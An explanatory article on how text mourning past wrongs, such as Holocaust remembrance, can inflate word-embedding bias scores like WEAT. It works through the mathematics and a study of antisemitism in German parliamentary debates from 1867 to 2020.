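# Sentiment and valence confounds in bias tests: when text about past wrongs scores as bias against the group it names

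## What does a word association test for bias measure?

A word association test for bias is a statistical test of whether words for one social group lie closer to unpleasant words than words for another group do. Researchers run these tests on bodies of text and on language models. The method is adapted from an older psychology test that uses people's reaction times for the same purpose. The best-known version for text is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), published in *Science* in 2017.

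Text that mourns or condemns past wrongs against a group can raise the group's score, which researchers usually read as a sign of prejudice. Speeches of this kind put the victims' name next to words such as "murder", "death" and "tragedy", so they can push the score the same way that hostile speeches do. *Diachronic Analysis of German Parliamentary Proceedings* (Walter, Kirschner and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason why one of its measures of antisemitism stayed level after the war. Statisticians call this a confound, meaning something other than the thing being measured that affects the score.

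### Word embeddings

WEAT works on word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that stands for a word. The numbers define an arrow (a vector) in a space with one dimension per number. A program learns a word's numbers from the other words that appear near it in a large body of text.

"Coffee" and "tea" both often appear near "cup", "drink" and "morning". One version of the widely used method word2vec trains by predicting a missing word from the few words on either side of it, and adjusts the numbers in its word vectors slightly after each prediction. Because it has to predict "coffee" in some sentences and "tea" in others from similar neighbours, the adjustments push the two vectors in similar directions. This reflects what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Words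 that often appear side by side also tend to end up with fairly similar vectors, partly because they share the rest of the sentence as neighbours.

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced WEAT using vectors from another method, GloVe. In GloVe, the similarity of two vectors depends on how likely the two words are to occur close together. GloVe's developers had trained these vectors on 840 billion words of web text, producing a vector of 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct word forms. Compressing the co-occurrence counts into 300 numbers per word amplifies faint patterns. Caliskan and colleagues point to earlier pilot work in which raw counts gave much weaker results.

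Each word gets one vector for all its uses. The vector for "Jewish" combines every use of the word in the training text, including those in slurs and eulogies.

### The Implicit Association Test

WEAT is modeled on a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* to measure attitudes that people will not or cannot report. A person first sorts the names of flowers and insects with a left and a right key, then sorts pleasant and unpleasant words with the same two keys. The third step alternates the two tasks, so that flowers and pleasant words, for example, share a key. The fourth step swaps the keys for flowers and insects, and the fifth combines the tasks again, now with insects and pleasant words on one key. People respond faster when they associate the categories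 that share a key, and the difference in speed is the score. For 32 students, the difference for flowers and insects averaged 167 milliseconds. Korean American and Japanese American students were each faster when their own group's names shared a key with pleasant words, and so were White students who described themselves as unprejudiced. The scores correlated only weakly with the attitudes participants reported, at about 0.25 on average.

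### WEAT step by step

WEAT tests word vectors instead of the student, and uses their geometry instead of the reaction time. It takes four lists of words. Two lists, $X$ and $Y$, hold target words, which stand for the groups being compared. For example, $X$ might contain "church" and "pastor", and $Y$ might contain "synagogue" and "rabbi". The other two lists, $A$ and $B$, hold attribute words, such as pleasant words in $A$ and unpleasant words in $B$.

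The basic measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The association score of a single target word $w$ is its average cosine with the pleasant words minus its average cosine with the unpleasant ones:

$$s(w)=m_A(w)-m_B(w),\qquad m_A(w)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)$$

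Here $|A|$ is the number of words in $A$, and $m_B(w)$ is the same kind of average for the words in $B$. A positive score means that the word lies closer to the pleasant list. The test statistic adds up the scores in each group and takes the difference:

$$S=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

The size of $S$ depends on how many words the lists hold, so researchers mostly report the effect size $d$. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the scores of all the target words together:

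$$d=\frac{\bar s_X-\bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

The two terms in the numerator are the groups' average scores, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the target lists are equally long, $d$ cannot exceed 2, which it reaches when all the words in $X$ share one score and all the words in $Y$ share a lower one.

The last step is a permutation test, which checks whether the gap could be an accident of which words happened to land in which list. The program pools the target words, deals them into two equal halves in every possible way, and computes $S$ for each deal. The p-value is the share of deals that give a larger $S$ than the real grouping:

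$$p=\frac{\text{number of deals with a larger }S}{\text{number of all deals}}$$

With eight words per group, there are 12,870 ways to divide the words between the two groups. With twenty-five per group, there are about 126 trillion, so in practice a program tests a random sample of them. A small p-value means that the actual groups separate the scores better than nearly all arbitrary splits would, but it doesn't show why the scores differ.

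Some invented numbers show what can hide inside a single $d$:

| Target word | Average cosine with pleasant words | Average cosine with unpleasant words | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| church | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| pastor | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| synagogue | 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| rabbi | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The Christian words average 0.11 and the Jewish words −0.01. The difference is 0.12 and the standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.064, so $d$ is about 1.9, almost the maximum. Both groups are equally close to the pleasant words, so the whole gap comes from the unpleasant words. The same $d$ could arise if both groups were equally close to the unpleasant words but text about churches used unusually pleasant language. A variant, the single-category WEAT, avoids the comparison between groups by scoring one target at a time. The raw gap is also modest. If every association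 score were a tenth as large, $d$ would not change, because the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten such tests and found the same pattern as in the IAT results. For example, European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. Some effects were larger than those for people. The association of male names with career words and female names with family words had an effect size of $d = 1.81$, compared with 0.72 in the corresponding IAT. This difference doesn't show that the web is more sexist than the people who took the IAT, because, as Caliskan and colleagues warn, the "subjects" in WEAT are words. The value of 1.81 describes how cleanly the vectors of eight male and eight female names separate, not how strongly anybody feels.

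Researchers now use the test well beyond its original setting. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, list uses on clinical notes, legal opinions and old travel literature, and versions for images, speech and video. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied it to job advertisements with two current embedding models, from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, adapted it to models that generate text. They kept the original word lists but replaced the cosine with the probability that a model produces an attribute word after a target word, and found all ten of the original associations in each of three models.

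The measurement itself has known problems. In many models the word vectors lie in a narrow cone, so any two words look alike. Ono and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.997 between randomly chosen vectors in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. When they corrected the geometry for seven models on the ten standard tests, over 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance. A second problem is that a WEAT score may not predict what a system does. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) compared scores with the behaviour of systems that use the embeddings, such as hate speech detectors. With word lists matched to the bias under study, the scores had moderate to high correlations with some measures of behaviour and little or none with others. The valence confound is separate from both problems.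 Even with perfect geometry, a WEAT score would include a group's association with murder if the text made that association because someone murdered the group's members.

### The unpleasant words

Six of the ten original tests use pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, so a good deal hangs on which words these are. The lists come from the IAT. Greenwald and colleagues chose the words from a 1986 study by Bellezza, Greenwald and Banaji, in which college students rated words for pleasantness, and Caliskan and colleagues took the lists over for WEAT. On the pleasant side are words such as "love", "peace", "honest", "rainbow" and "vacation". The 1998 paper prints 27 unpleasant words, of which each experiment used 25 ("bomb" and "evil" only in the experiment on Black and White names, "agony" and "prison" only in the others). They fall roughly into kinds:

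| What the word names | Words |
|---|---|
| Something that befalls people, or what they feel when it does | murder, assault, abuse, kill, death, accident, crash, disaster, tragedy, bomb, sickness, cancer, poverty, divorce, jail, prison, grief, agony |
| A quality of a thing or person | ugly, rotten, evil, filth, stink |
| Hard to place | hatred, poison, pollute, vomit |

The sorting could be disputed, since "jail" may suggest a prisoner's guilt or an unjust arrest, and "hatred" may be what a group feels or what it faces. Still, eighteen of the 27 words are in the first row. Calling a group "rotten" insults it, but "murder" involves a killer and a victim, and the group's name can stand for either.

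This mixture hardly matters for the IAT, because the words only have to be easy to sort. A student who sees "murder" presses the key for unpleasant without having to consider who murdered whom. WEAT uses the same words as fixed points in a space that a program has built from real sentences, so the distance from "murder" to a group's name depends on what those sentences were about. The lists have also been used in other languages. Walter and colleagues used a German translation, with *Mord* (murder), *Tod* (death) and *Trauer* (grief) among the unpleasant words.

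### Valence, sentiment, regard and stance

In 1986, the students rated valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a word's meaning is, whatever the word is about. Valence is easy to confuse with attitudes. Hodel and colleagues, for example, describe it as "pleasantness, sentiments, attitudes". Treating these as the same thing causes few problems for flowers and insects, but researchers have found reasons to distinguish several notions when the text is about people.

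Sentiment is the overall positive or negative tone of a text, while regard is how highly or poorly the text makes the reader think of a group. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "regard" because measuring tone alone missed bias in machine-written sentences. One of its examples describes someone who was known for his kindness and had died alone, which is negative in sentiment but positive in regard. Another describes a pimp whose friend is happy, which is positive in sentiment but negative in regard. Under the paper's instructions to annotators, a murder by a neighbour doesn't change regard for the victim, because it is an external event and not a characteristic of the victim.

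Stance is whether the writer is for or against a given target. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, stress that readers often have to infer it and that the target need not appear in the text. For example, someone who calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in a Republican primary is probably against Donald Trump. The label also depends on how one words the target, so a tweet in favour of legal abortion counts as "against" if the target is the pro-life movement.

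A sentence from an imagined memorial speech pulls the four apart: "We mourn the Jewish neighbours whom this town helped to murder."

| Measure | Result for the sentence |
|---|---|
| Valence of its words | Very unpleasant for "mourn" and "murder", mildly pleasant for "neighbours" |
| Sentiment | Negative |
| Regard for Jews | Unchanged, by the rule of Sheng and colleagues |
| Stance towards Jews | In favour |

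(Regard for the town is another matter. It goes down.)

Such mismatches are common outside memorial speeches too. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) found that more than half of the supportive posts in each of two datasets were negative in sentiment, because people tend to argue for a cause by complaining about whatever stands in its way. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) gives an example of the reverse, a tweet that opposes legal abortion in entirely positive language. Sentiment matches regard more closely than it matches stance. In Sheng and colleagues' data, human labels for sentiment and regard correlated at 0.95 in sentences about how people see someone and at 0.70 in sentences about someone's job. None of these datasets consists of remembrance text, where the gap is plausibly wider because writers tend to be more sympathetic when the subject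 is grimmer.

Of the four, WEAT with the standard lists directly measures only valence. The lists came from ratings of valence, and a word's vector blends all its uses without separating them by who was speaking or which side they took. The score can still track hostility in a text where hostile writers are the main people putting a group's name near unpleasant words, which is probably true of many of the texts researchers have used it on.

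## How can a speech of remembrance raise the bias score?

A speech about the Holocaust is likely to contain a phrase such as "the murder of six million Jews". "Murder" and "Jews" are four words apart, close enough for an embedding program to count them as neighbours. Walter and colleagues used a window of five words on either side for the German debates. Training on many such phrases moves the vectors for "murder" and "Jews" closer together, even though the speakers are mourning the victims. Because "murder" is on the standard list of unpleasant words, the group's association score then falls and the gap to the comparison group grows.

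The window's width matters a little. In "We mourn the Jewish neighbours whom this town helped to murder", "murder" comes seven words after "Jewish", so a five-word window pairs "Jewish" with "mourn" but leaves out "murder". A ten-word window includes both. *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) used a ten-word window to study how the *New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people between 1986 and 2015.

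### From shared sentences to close vectors

The mathematics is clearest for skip-gram, the version of word2vec that predicts a word's neighbours from the word. It keeps two vectors for every word, one for the word itself and one for its use as a neighbour. For each pair in the text, the program adjusts the word's vector and the neighbour's vector to raise their dot product $x$, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For each real neighbour, it also draws $k$ random ones and lowers their dot products with the word.

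Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this ends. Say that a word and a neighbour occur together $n$ times, and that chance alone would produce $E$ such pairs. The upward push is $n\,\sigma(-x)$ and the downward push is $kE\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The pushes cancel when $e^x=n/(kE)$, which gives

$$x=\log\frac{n}{E}-\log k$$

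The first term is a much older and simpler statistic, pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}=\log\frac{n}{E}$$

Skip-gram reproduces PMI minus a constant if it has enough dimensions. With a few hundred, it can only approximate this, and it gives more weight to frequent pairs.

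As an invented example, suppose a body of text yields 10 million pairs of a word and a neighbour. "Jewish" is the word in 2,000 of them, and "murder" is the neighbour in 5,000. The expected number of "Jewish" and "murder" pairs by chance is 2,000 × 5,000 / 10,000,000 = 1. If the text has 40, the PMI is log 40, or about 3.7. "Christian" is the word in 4,000 pairs, so the expected number with "murder" is 2. If the text has exactly 2, the PMI is 0.

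Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, propose using the difference between two PMIs as a bias score in its own right. This score is easy to interpret. In the invented text, it means that "murder" is 40 times as likely to appear near "Jewish" as near "Christian". In the English Wikipedia, they found "nurse" 3.73 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones. Across a list of occupations, their score correlated with the actual share of women about as well as embeddings did (0.69, against 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe). But switching to PMI doesn't remove the confound, because 40 pairs from memorial speeches and 40 pairs from hostile pamphlets give the same score.

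The chance count $E$ explains why remembrance can have so much influence. A name that turns up in debates on every subject has a large $E$ with "murder", so a few grim speeches hardly move it. A rare name has a small one. In the German debates, Walter and colleagues found that *Jude* ("Jew") never reached 6 uses per 100,000 words in any period, so a modest number of commemorative debates could supply a large share of its neighbours. *Deutsch* ("German") must occur in many of the same speeches, sometimes as a description of the murderers. But a German parliament also uses it when it talks about pensions and railways. The victims' name may therefore end up closer to "murder" than the perpetrators' name does. (Rarity can also distort a score for reasons unrelated to subject matter, as van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias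 Across Regions*, found.)

The derivation concerns a word's vector and a neighbour's vector, whereas WEAT normally compares two word vectors. *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018) points out that the cosine between two word vectors measures whether the words share neighbours, not exactly whether they occur together. The two usually coincide, but a speech can also raise the score without using any word from the unpleasant list. If it puts "Jews" near "victims", "deported" and "camp", and other speeches put "murder" near the same three words, the vectors for "Jews" and "murder" will move towards each other. German speakers often refer to the Holocaust as an *Ermordung* (a killing), which is not on the German list, but its neighbours are probably much like those of *Mord* (murder), which is.

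The attribute lists also affect the score. The German list has 23 unpleasant words, and at least eight of them could easily appear in a speech about the Holocaust: the words for murder, death, grief, hatred, catastrophe, tragedy, agony and "to kill". Such a speech might also use the words for peace, freedom, honour and family, which are on the pleasant list and would lower the score, so remembrance doesn't necessarily raise it. Pleasant words can mislead too. Mendelsohn and colleagues averaged the pleasantness of the words in each newspaper paragraph on a scale from 0 to 1. One paragraph scored 0.776, largely because it contained "mother" and "father", but it was about a girl whose friend was not allowed to visit her father's home because he was gay.

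### Who did what to whom

Static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, largely lose who did what to whom. "The neighbours murdered the Jews" and "The Jews murdered the neighbours" contain the same five words, so with a five-word window they add the same word pairs to the co-occurrence count, including "murdered" with "neighbours" and "murdered" with "Jews".

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) give the example of "food" and "eat" in *Multiplex Word Embeddings for Selectional Preference Acquisition*. Word2vec and GloVe vectors capture that the two words are closely related, but not whether food is the eater or the thing eaten. The team tested how well different embeddings match people's judgments of which nouns make plausible subjects for a verb, such as "dog" for "bark". The correlation was 0.32 for word2vec, 0.57 for GloVe and 0.76 for the team's own model, which learns additional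 vectors for each grammatical relation.

A name's other neighbours probably preserve some trace of whether it refers to victims or perpetrators. The names of victims tend to appear near "survivors" and "memorial", and those of perpetrators near "trial" and "convicted". This has little effect on a WEAT score, because the test only takes cosines with the words on its lists, and "murder" is likely to be close to both kinds of name.

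Denials have the same problem, because "They did not murder anyone" still puts "they" near "murder" and only adds "not" as another neighbour. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) reports a related weakness in whole sentences. With FastText, another static method, negated sentences lay closer to the originals than lightly altered ones did.

Language models that process whole sentences keep more of this information, although it can have surprisingly little influence on their vectors. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) started from 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". They compared each with a passive version that means the same ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a version that reverses the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models they tested (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon), the original's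 vector was closer to that of the reversed version than to that of the passive one. People who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive version more similar. Some of BERT's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, did capture the roles. These models are small by current standards and were trained only to predict words, so the result is a poor guide to whether a current chatbot can tell who saved whom. It is more relevant to bias tests that compare a model's internal vectors.

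### A worked example

The table below gives invented cosines for text that often commemorates the Holocaust. It compares one Jewish term and one Christian term with four pleasant and four unpleasant attribute words. The last column gives each attribute word's contribution to the gap between the two terms.

| Attribute word | Jewish term | Christian term | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
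| peace | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| love | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0250 |
| family | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| gift | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| murder | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.0875 |
| death | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.0375 |
| filth | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| stink | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The Jewish term's average cosine is 0.15 with the pleasant words and 0.225 with the unpleasant ones, so its association score is 0.15 − 0.225 = −0.075. The Christian term's averages are 0.20 and 0.10, so its score is +0.10. The gap between the two scores is 0.175, which on the usual reading means this text is biased against Jews.

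The last column shows where the gap comes from. Because association scores are built from averages, the gap is a sum with one term for each attribute word. Writing $J$ and $C$ for the Jewish and Christian terms:

$$s(C)-s(J)=\sum_{a\in A}\frac{\cos(C,a)-\cos(J,a)}{|A|}+\sum_{b\in B}\frac{\cos(J,b)-\cos(C,b)}{|B|}$$

"Murder" contributes (0.45 − 0.10) / 4 = 0.0875, which is half of the gap. "Death" adds 0.0375, bringing the total to 0.125. "Filth" and "stink", the two words on the list that would work as insults, add nothing. The pleasant words contribute the remaining 0.05.

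This split is exact, and it costs nothing beyond the cosines that the test already needs. With several target words per group, one uses each group's average cosine in place of $\cos(J,a)$ and $\cos(C,a)$. The split also carries over to the effect size, since dividing the gap by the standard deviation divides every contribution by the same number. (With only one word per group, as here, the effect size is always 2 and therefore useless.)

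The split doesn't explain why a given cosine is high. Rekabsaz and colleagues show how to look for the reason, using vectors in which each number stands for one neighbouring word. In their Wikipedia data, the neighbours that contributed most to the link between "nurse" and the female words included "midwife" and "matron". The same breakdown for "Jewish" and "murder" might turn up "victims" and "remember", or "conspiracy".

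### The comparison group

Half of the calculation concerns the other group. Suppose the text mentions Christians mostly alongside holidays and family life, so that the Christian term's cosine with "family" is 0.45 instead of 0.25, and its cosine with "gift" is 0.30 instead of 0.10. Its association score rises to 0.20 and the gap widens from 0.175 to 0.275, although nothing in the text about Jews has changed. This could easily happen with real word lists, since Walter and colleagues' Christian list includes words for Easter and baptism, and their pleasant list includes words for holidays, family and gift.

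A comparison with another persecuted group would lower the score instead. If that group's term had cosines of 0.40 with "murder" and 0.35 with "death", and otherwise matched the Jewish term, the gap would shrink to 0.0125. A researcher might then conclude that the text is nearly free of bias, when the gap is small only because both groups' terms are similarly associated with atrocities.

There may be no neutral term for comparison. Mendelsohn and colleagues considered comparing "gay" with "straight" or "heterosexual", but found that the newspaper used those labels only when it was already discussing LGBTQ people. They settled on "American", and warned that it was "by no means a neutral control variable", since the newspaper is American.

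### Hostility, victims and perpetrators

A high score can come from hostile text, from text about harm to the group, or from text about harm that members of the group did to others. Three invented sentences about an imaginary people show the difference:

| Sentence | What it expresses | Unpleasant word near "islanders" |
|---|---|---|
| "The islanders are filth." | Hostility to the group | filth |
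| "The soldiers murdered the islanders." | Harm to the group | murder |
| "The islanders murdered the soldiers." | Harm by the group | murder |

Splitting the score by attribute word can help separate insults from talk of killing. If we moved the Jewish term's surplus in the worked example from "murder" and "death" to "filth" and "stink", its four unpleasant cosines would become 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.20. The average would still be 0.225 and the gap 0.175, but the insults would now contribute 0.125 of the gap, and "murder" and "death" would contribute nothing. A researcher who reports only the total can't tell these two texts apart.

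A large contribution from "murder" is harder to interpret, because the group's members may be the victims or the killers, and text that calls them killers may be accurate reporting or slander. For centuries, antisemites falsely accused Jews of murdering Christian children. Text that repeats this accusation would be extremely hostile to Jews, but it would bring "Jews" close to "murder" just as a speech remembering murdered Jews would.

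News coverage of harm to a group can move the group's name closer to unpleasant words in an embedding. In October 1998 two men murdered Matthew Shepard, a gay student in Wyoming, and one of them went on trial the following year. When Mendelsohn and colleagues trained embeddings on each year of the *New York Times* separately, the words nearest to "gay" were more unpleasant in 1999 than in almost any other year. The 500 nearest included "Wyoming", "homicidal", "imprisoned" and "hatred". The link to the murder is inferred from these words, but it's hard to see what else would have put "Wyoming" among them. Mendelsohn and colleagues don't treat the shift as just an artefact, because they think constant coverage of such harm could itself feed negative views of the group.

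The sentences still show who harmed whom, and methods that use grammar can recover some of that information. *Connotation Frames* (2015) gives the example "x violated y", in which the writer casts x as the antagonist and invites sympathy for y. Mendelsohn and colleagues used word scores from that project, which rate the writer's view of the attacker at −0.6 and of the victim at +0.23 for the verb "attack". *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) used another method to score how coverage of the #MeToo movement portrayed each person. The people portrayed most negatively were all men accused of sexual harassment, even though words like "harassment" and "assault" must often have appeared just as close to their accusers' names.

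## What did the study of German parliamentary debates find?

Walter and colleagues measured antisemitism in German parliamentary speeches from 1867 to 2020. Their average score rose until the Weimar Republic (1918–1933) and mostly fell afterwards, which fits the usual account of German history. But one of the seven scores in that average, based on ordinary pleasant and unpleasant words, stayed about level after World War II. Walter and colleagues attribute this to speeches about the Holocaust, but they didn't test this explanation, and several others fit part of the evidence.

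### The corpus

The team's corpus, *DeuParl*, combines 5,446 transcripts from the Reichstag and its forerunners with 4,260 from the Bundestag, which first met in 1949. The Bundestag transcripts cover only West Germany until 1990.

| Period | Years | Tokens (running words) |
|---|---|---|
| German Empire, first part | 1867–1890 | 40,585,912 |
| German Empire, second part | 1890–1918 | 77,175,976 |
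| Weimar Republic | 1918–1933 | 35,838,922 |
| Nazi period | 1933–1942 | 230,018 |
| Christian Democrats (CDU) in charge | 1949–1969 | 43,337,027 |
| Social Democrats (SPD) in charge | 1969–1982 | 35,208,879 |
| CDU in charge | 1982–1998 | 55,451,433 |
| SPD in charge | 1998–2005 | 28,614,189 |
| CDU in charge | 2005–2020 | 66,192,033 |

The Reichstag text comes from scanned pages. Walter and colleagues corrected a sample of several thousand lines by hand and found at least one scanning error in about 23% of them, a rate they considered acceptable for their purposes. *Zeitenwenden* (2024), on changes in German political language, leaves out the years before 1949 because the older text contains incoherent stretches. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) keeps those years and extends the corpus to June 2025. Random scanning errors tend to weaken the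 measured associations, so the scores before 1949 may be too low, and scores that look level over time could hide a real fall.

The Nazi-era slice makes up only 0.06% of the corpus because the regime largely abolished parliamentary work. *Jude* has a higher relative frequency there than in any other period, but it appears fewer than 14 times. Word2vec can't learn reliable vectors from so little text, so Walter and colleagues left the slice out of both tests that use embeddings but kept it for a third test, which uses co-occurrence counts. The peak in the Weimar Republic is therefore a peak among the other eight periods only, and we can't tell from it how the Nazi years would have scored.

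The team trained a separate word2vec model for each of those eight periods, using the version that predicts a missing word from the words around it, with 200 numbers per word. Separately trained models have no common axes, so one can't directly compare the vector for *Jude* in 1900 with the one in 2000. WEAT avoids this problem because it only uses cosines between words from the same period.

### The word lists

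The Christian list has 13 target words, including those for church, pastor, baptism, Bible, "Catholic" and "Protestant". The Jewish list has 15: the words for rabbi, synagogue, kosher, Talmud, orthodox, Judaism, Jew, Jewish, Moses, Abraham, Israel, Israelis and Zionist, plus *mosaisch* and *israelitisch*, two older words for "Jewish". Walter and colleagues defined Jews by religion, so they compared them with Christians instead of with "Germans" or "Aryans". They suspect this choice could make them underestimate antisemitism.

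They then compared the two groups on seven pairs of attribute lists, which they call views:

| View | Some positive words | Some negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | love, peace, family | murder, death, grief |
| Religion | holy, pious, believers | godless, devil, atheist |
| Economy | generous, selfless, thrifty | greedy, banker, usury |
| Patriotism | patriotic, loyal to the Reich | un-German, foreign, stateless |
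| Race | pure, superior, clean | impure, inferior, contaminated |
| Conspiracy | loyal, honest, powerless | treason, secret, influential |
| Ethics | virtuous, decent | corrupt, lecherous |

The sentiment view uses the translated WEAT lists, with 23 words on each side. The other six views draw on themes from Tripodi, Warglien and colleagues (2019). *Tracing Antisemitic Language Through Diachronic Embedding Projections* followed those themes through French books and periodicals from 1789 to 1914. The words in these six lists are mostly for faults, not misfortunes, so mourning should affect them less.

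For the Bundestag, Walter and colleagues added "usury" to the economy view and five words, including "patriot" and "stateless", to the patriotism view. They did not change the sentiment lists, which contain *Haß* (hatred) and *häßlich* (ugly) in the spelling that Germany officially gave up in the late 1990s. The team had tried to standardise old spellings but abandoned the attempt because it altered too much else. If the transcripts adopted the new spelling, the last two periods have hardly any uses of those two words in the listed spelling.

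### The three measures

For WEAT, the Christian words were the first group and the Jewish words the second, so a higher effect size means that the Jewish words lie closer to the negative list. Each period has seven effect sizes, one per view, and Walter and colleagues plot their average with a 95% confidence interval. They calculate this interval across the seven views, so it shows how much the effect sizes vary between views, not how uncertain each one is.

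The second measure, the Embedding Coherence Test (ECT), compares rankings. The program first averages the vectors of all the Christian words into one vector, and does the same for the Jewish words. It then merges the positive and negative attribute words into one list and takes the cosine of each average with every word on it. This gives two rankings of the attribute words, from closest to furthest. The score is the rank correlation between them:

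$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attribute words and $r_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$ (the formula assumes no ties). If both groups rank the words identically, $\rho$ is 1. A lower value means more bias, the reverse of WEAT.

Suppose that the Christian ranking is "peace", "family", "death", "murder" and the Jewish one is "murder", "peace", "family", "death". Three words differ by one rank and "murder" differs by three, so the squared differences add up to 12. Moving one word has lowered $\rho$ from 1, perfect agreement, to 1 − 72/60 = −0.2, slight disagreement. With the 46 words of the sentiment view, the same jump from last place to first would only lower $\rho$ to 0.87, but several grim words moving together would lower it further. ECT doesn't depend on which words are pleasant, so $\rho$ could also fall if the Jewish words were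 unusually close to "peace".

Walter and colleagues invented the third measure, the Co-occurrence Bias Test (CBT), for periods with too little text for embeddings. It starts from the PMI of each pair of words, with negative values set to zero. The program treats the words as points in a network and these values as the strengths of the links between them. It fixes the positive attribute words at 1 and the negative ones at 0. Every other word then receives the weighted average of its neighbours' scores:

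$$f(w)=\frac{\sum_v \mathrm{PPMI}(w,v)\,f(v)}{\sum_v \mathrm{PPMI}(w,v)}$$

PPMI is PMI with negative values set to zero. Each word's score depends on the scores of other words, so the program solves for all the scores at once.

In a small invented network, for example, "Jew" has a link of strength 1 to "peace" and one of strength 2 to "victim", and "victim" has a link of strength 3 to "murder". Solving the two equations gives scores of 0.18 for "victim" and 0.45 for "Jew". Without its link to "victim", "Jew" would score 1. The indirect link to "murder" therefore lowers the score of "Jew" by more than half, even though the two words never occur together in this network.

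In the last step, a t-test compares the average score of the Christian words with that of the Jewish words, and the t-statistic serves as the bias score. With 13 and 15 target words, the averages must differ by about 0.78 standard deviations for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. That is a large difference, and the required difference grows if some of the words are missing from a period.

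All three measures depend on which words appear in similar contexts, and all three use the same speeches and word lists. Memorial speeches could therefore shift all three toward more bias. If the measures agree, that is some evidence that the result isn't a quirk of one method, but it doesn't help distinguish grief from hostility.

### What the scores did

Average antisemitism as measured by WEAT rose from the first part of the Empire to the second, and peaked in the Weimar Republic. It then fell through the Bundestag periods, apart from a slight increase in 1982–1998, and ended below where it had started. The ECT average showed a similar pattern and also indicated most bias in the Weimar Republic. CBT broadly agreed, with less significant results. Walter and colleagues plot the scores without tabulating them, and their text describes only the rises and falls. (The caption to the WEAT charts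 states that higher scores mean lower bias. This is a slip, as the formula and the text both have it the other way round.)

CBT scores were also generally lower than WEAT scores. This didn't surprise the team, because earlier work had found that WEAT overestimates bias. The difference is larger than it looks, because CBT scores are t-statistics and WEAT scores are effect sizes. With these word lists, a t-statistic is roughly 2.6 times as large as an effect size for the same separation between the groups, so CBT scores should have been higher if the groups had been equally far apart in both tests.

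There is separate evidence that the Weimar peak reflects hostility. Walter and colleagues traced the words nearest to *Judentum* (Judaism) through the three Reichstag periods before 1933, using embeddings aligned across periods. In the Weimar Republic, the word moved towards *Bolschewismus* (Bolshevism) and *Weltkapitalismus* (world capitalism), both of which antisemites of the time blamed on Jews. Niklas Friedrich independently reimplemented the study's methods and reproduced its results, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

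After the war, the patriotism score seemed to drop, while the sentiment score appeared to stay consistent, even in the Bundestag periods. Some of the drop may come from the word lists. The patriotism lists include words such as *königstreu* (loyal to the king) and *Reichsfeind* (enemy of the Reich), which had little use in a republic that no longer called itself a Reich, and the team changed these lists in 1949. But the average across all seven views also fell.

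### Remembrance as the explanation

Walter and colleagues say the sentiment score stayed level because debate shifted towards Germany's responsibility for the Holocaust and the need for remembrance. They write that such debate is "per se not antisemitically biased, but carries a negative sentiment".

The contrast between the views supports this, because speeches about the Holocaust would put Jewish words near "murder" much more often than near "un-German" or "greedy". The same study's scores for anti-communism add a little more support. There the team used the same sentiment lists to compare communist with conservative words. The sentiment score was the higher one at first, but in the last periods the scores for political and propaganda words overtook it. So the sentiment lists don't always give a persistently high score in Bundestag German. (The comparison is loose, because the team replaced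 many of the communist and conservative words in 1949.)

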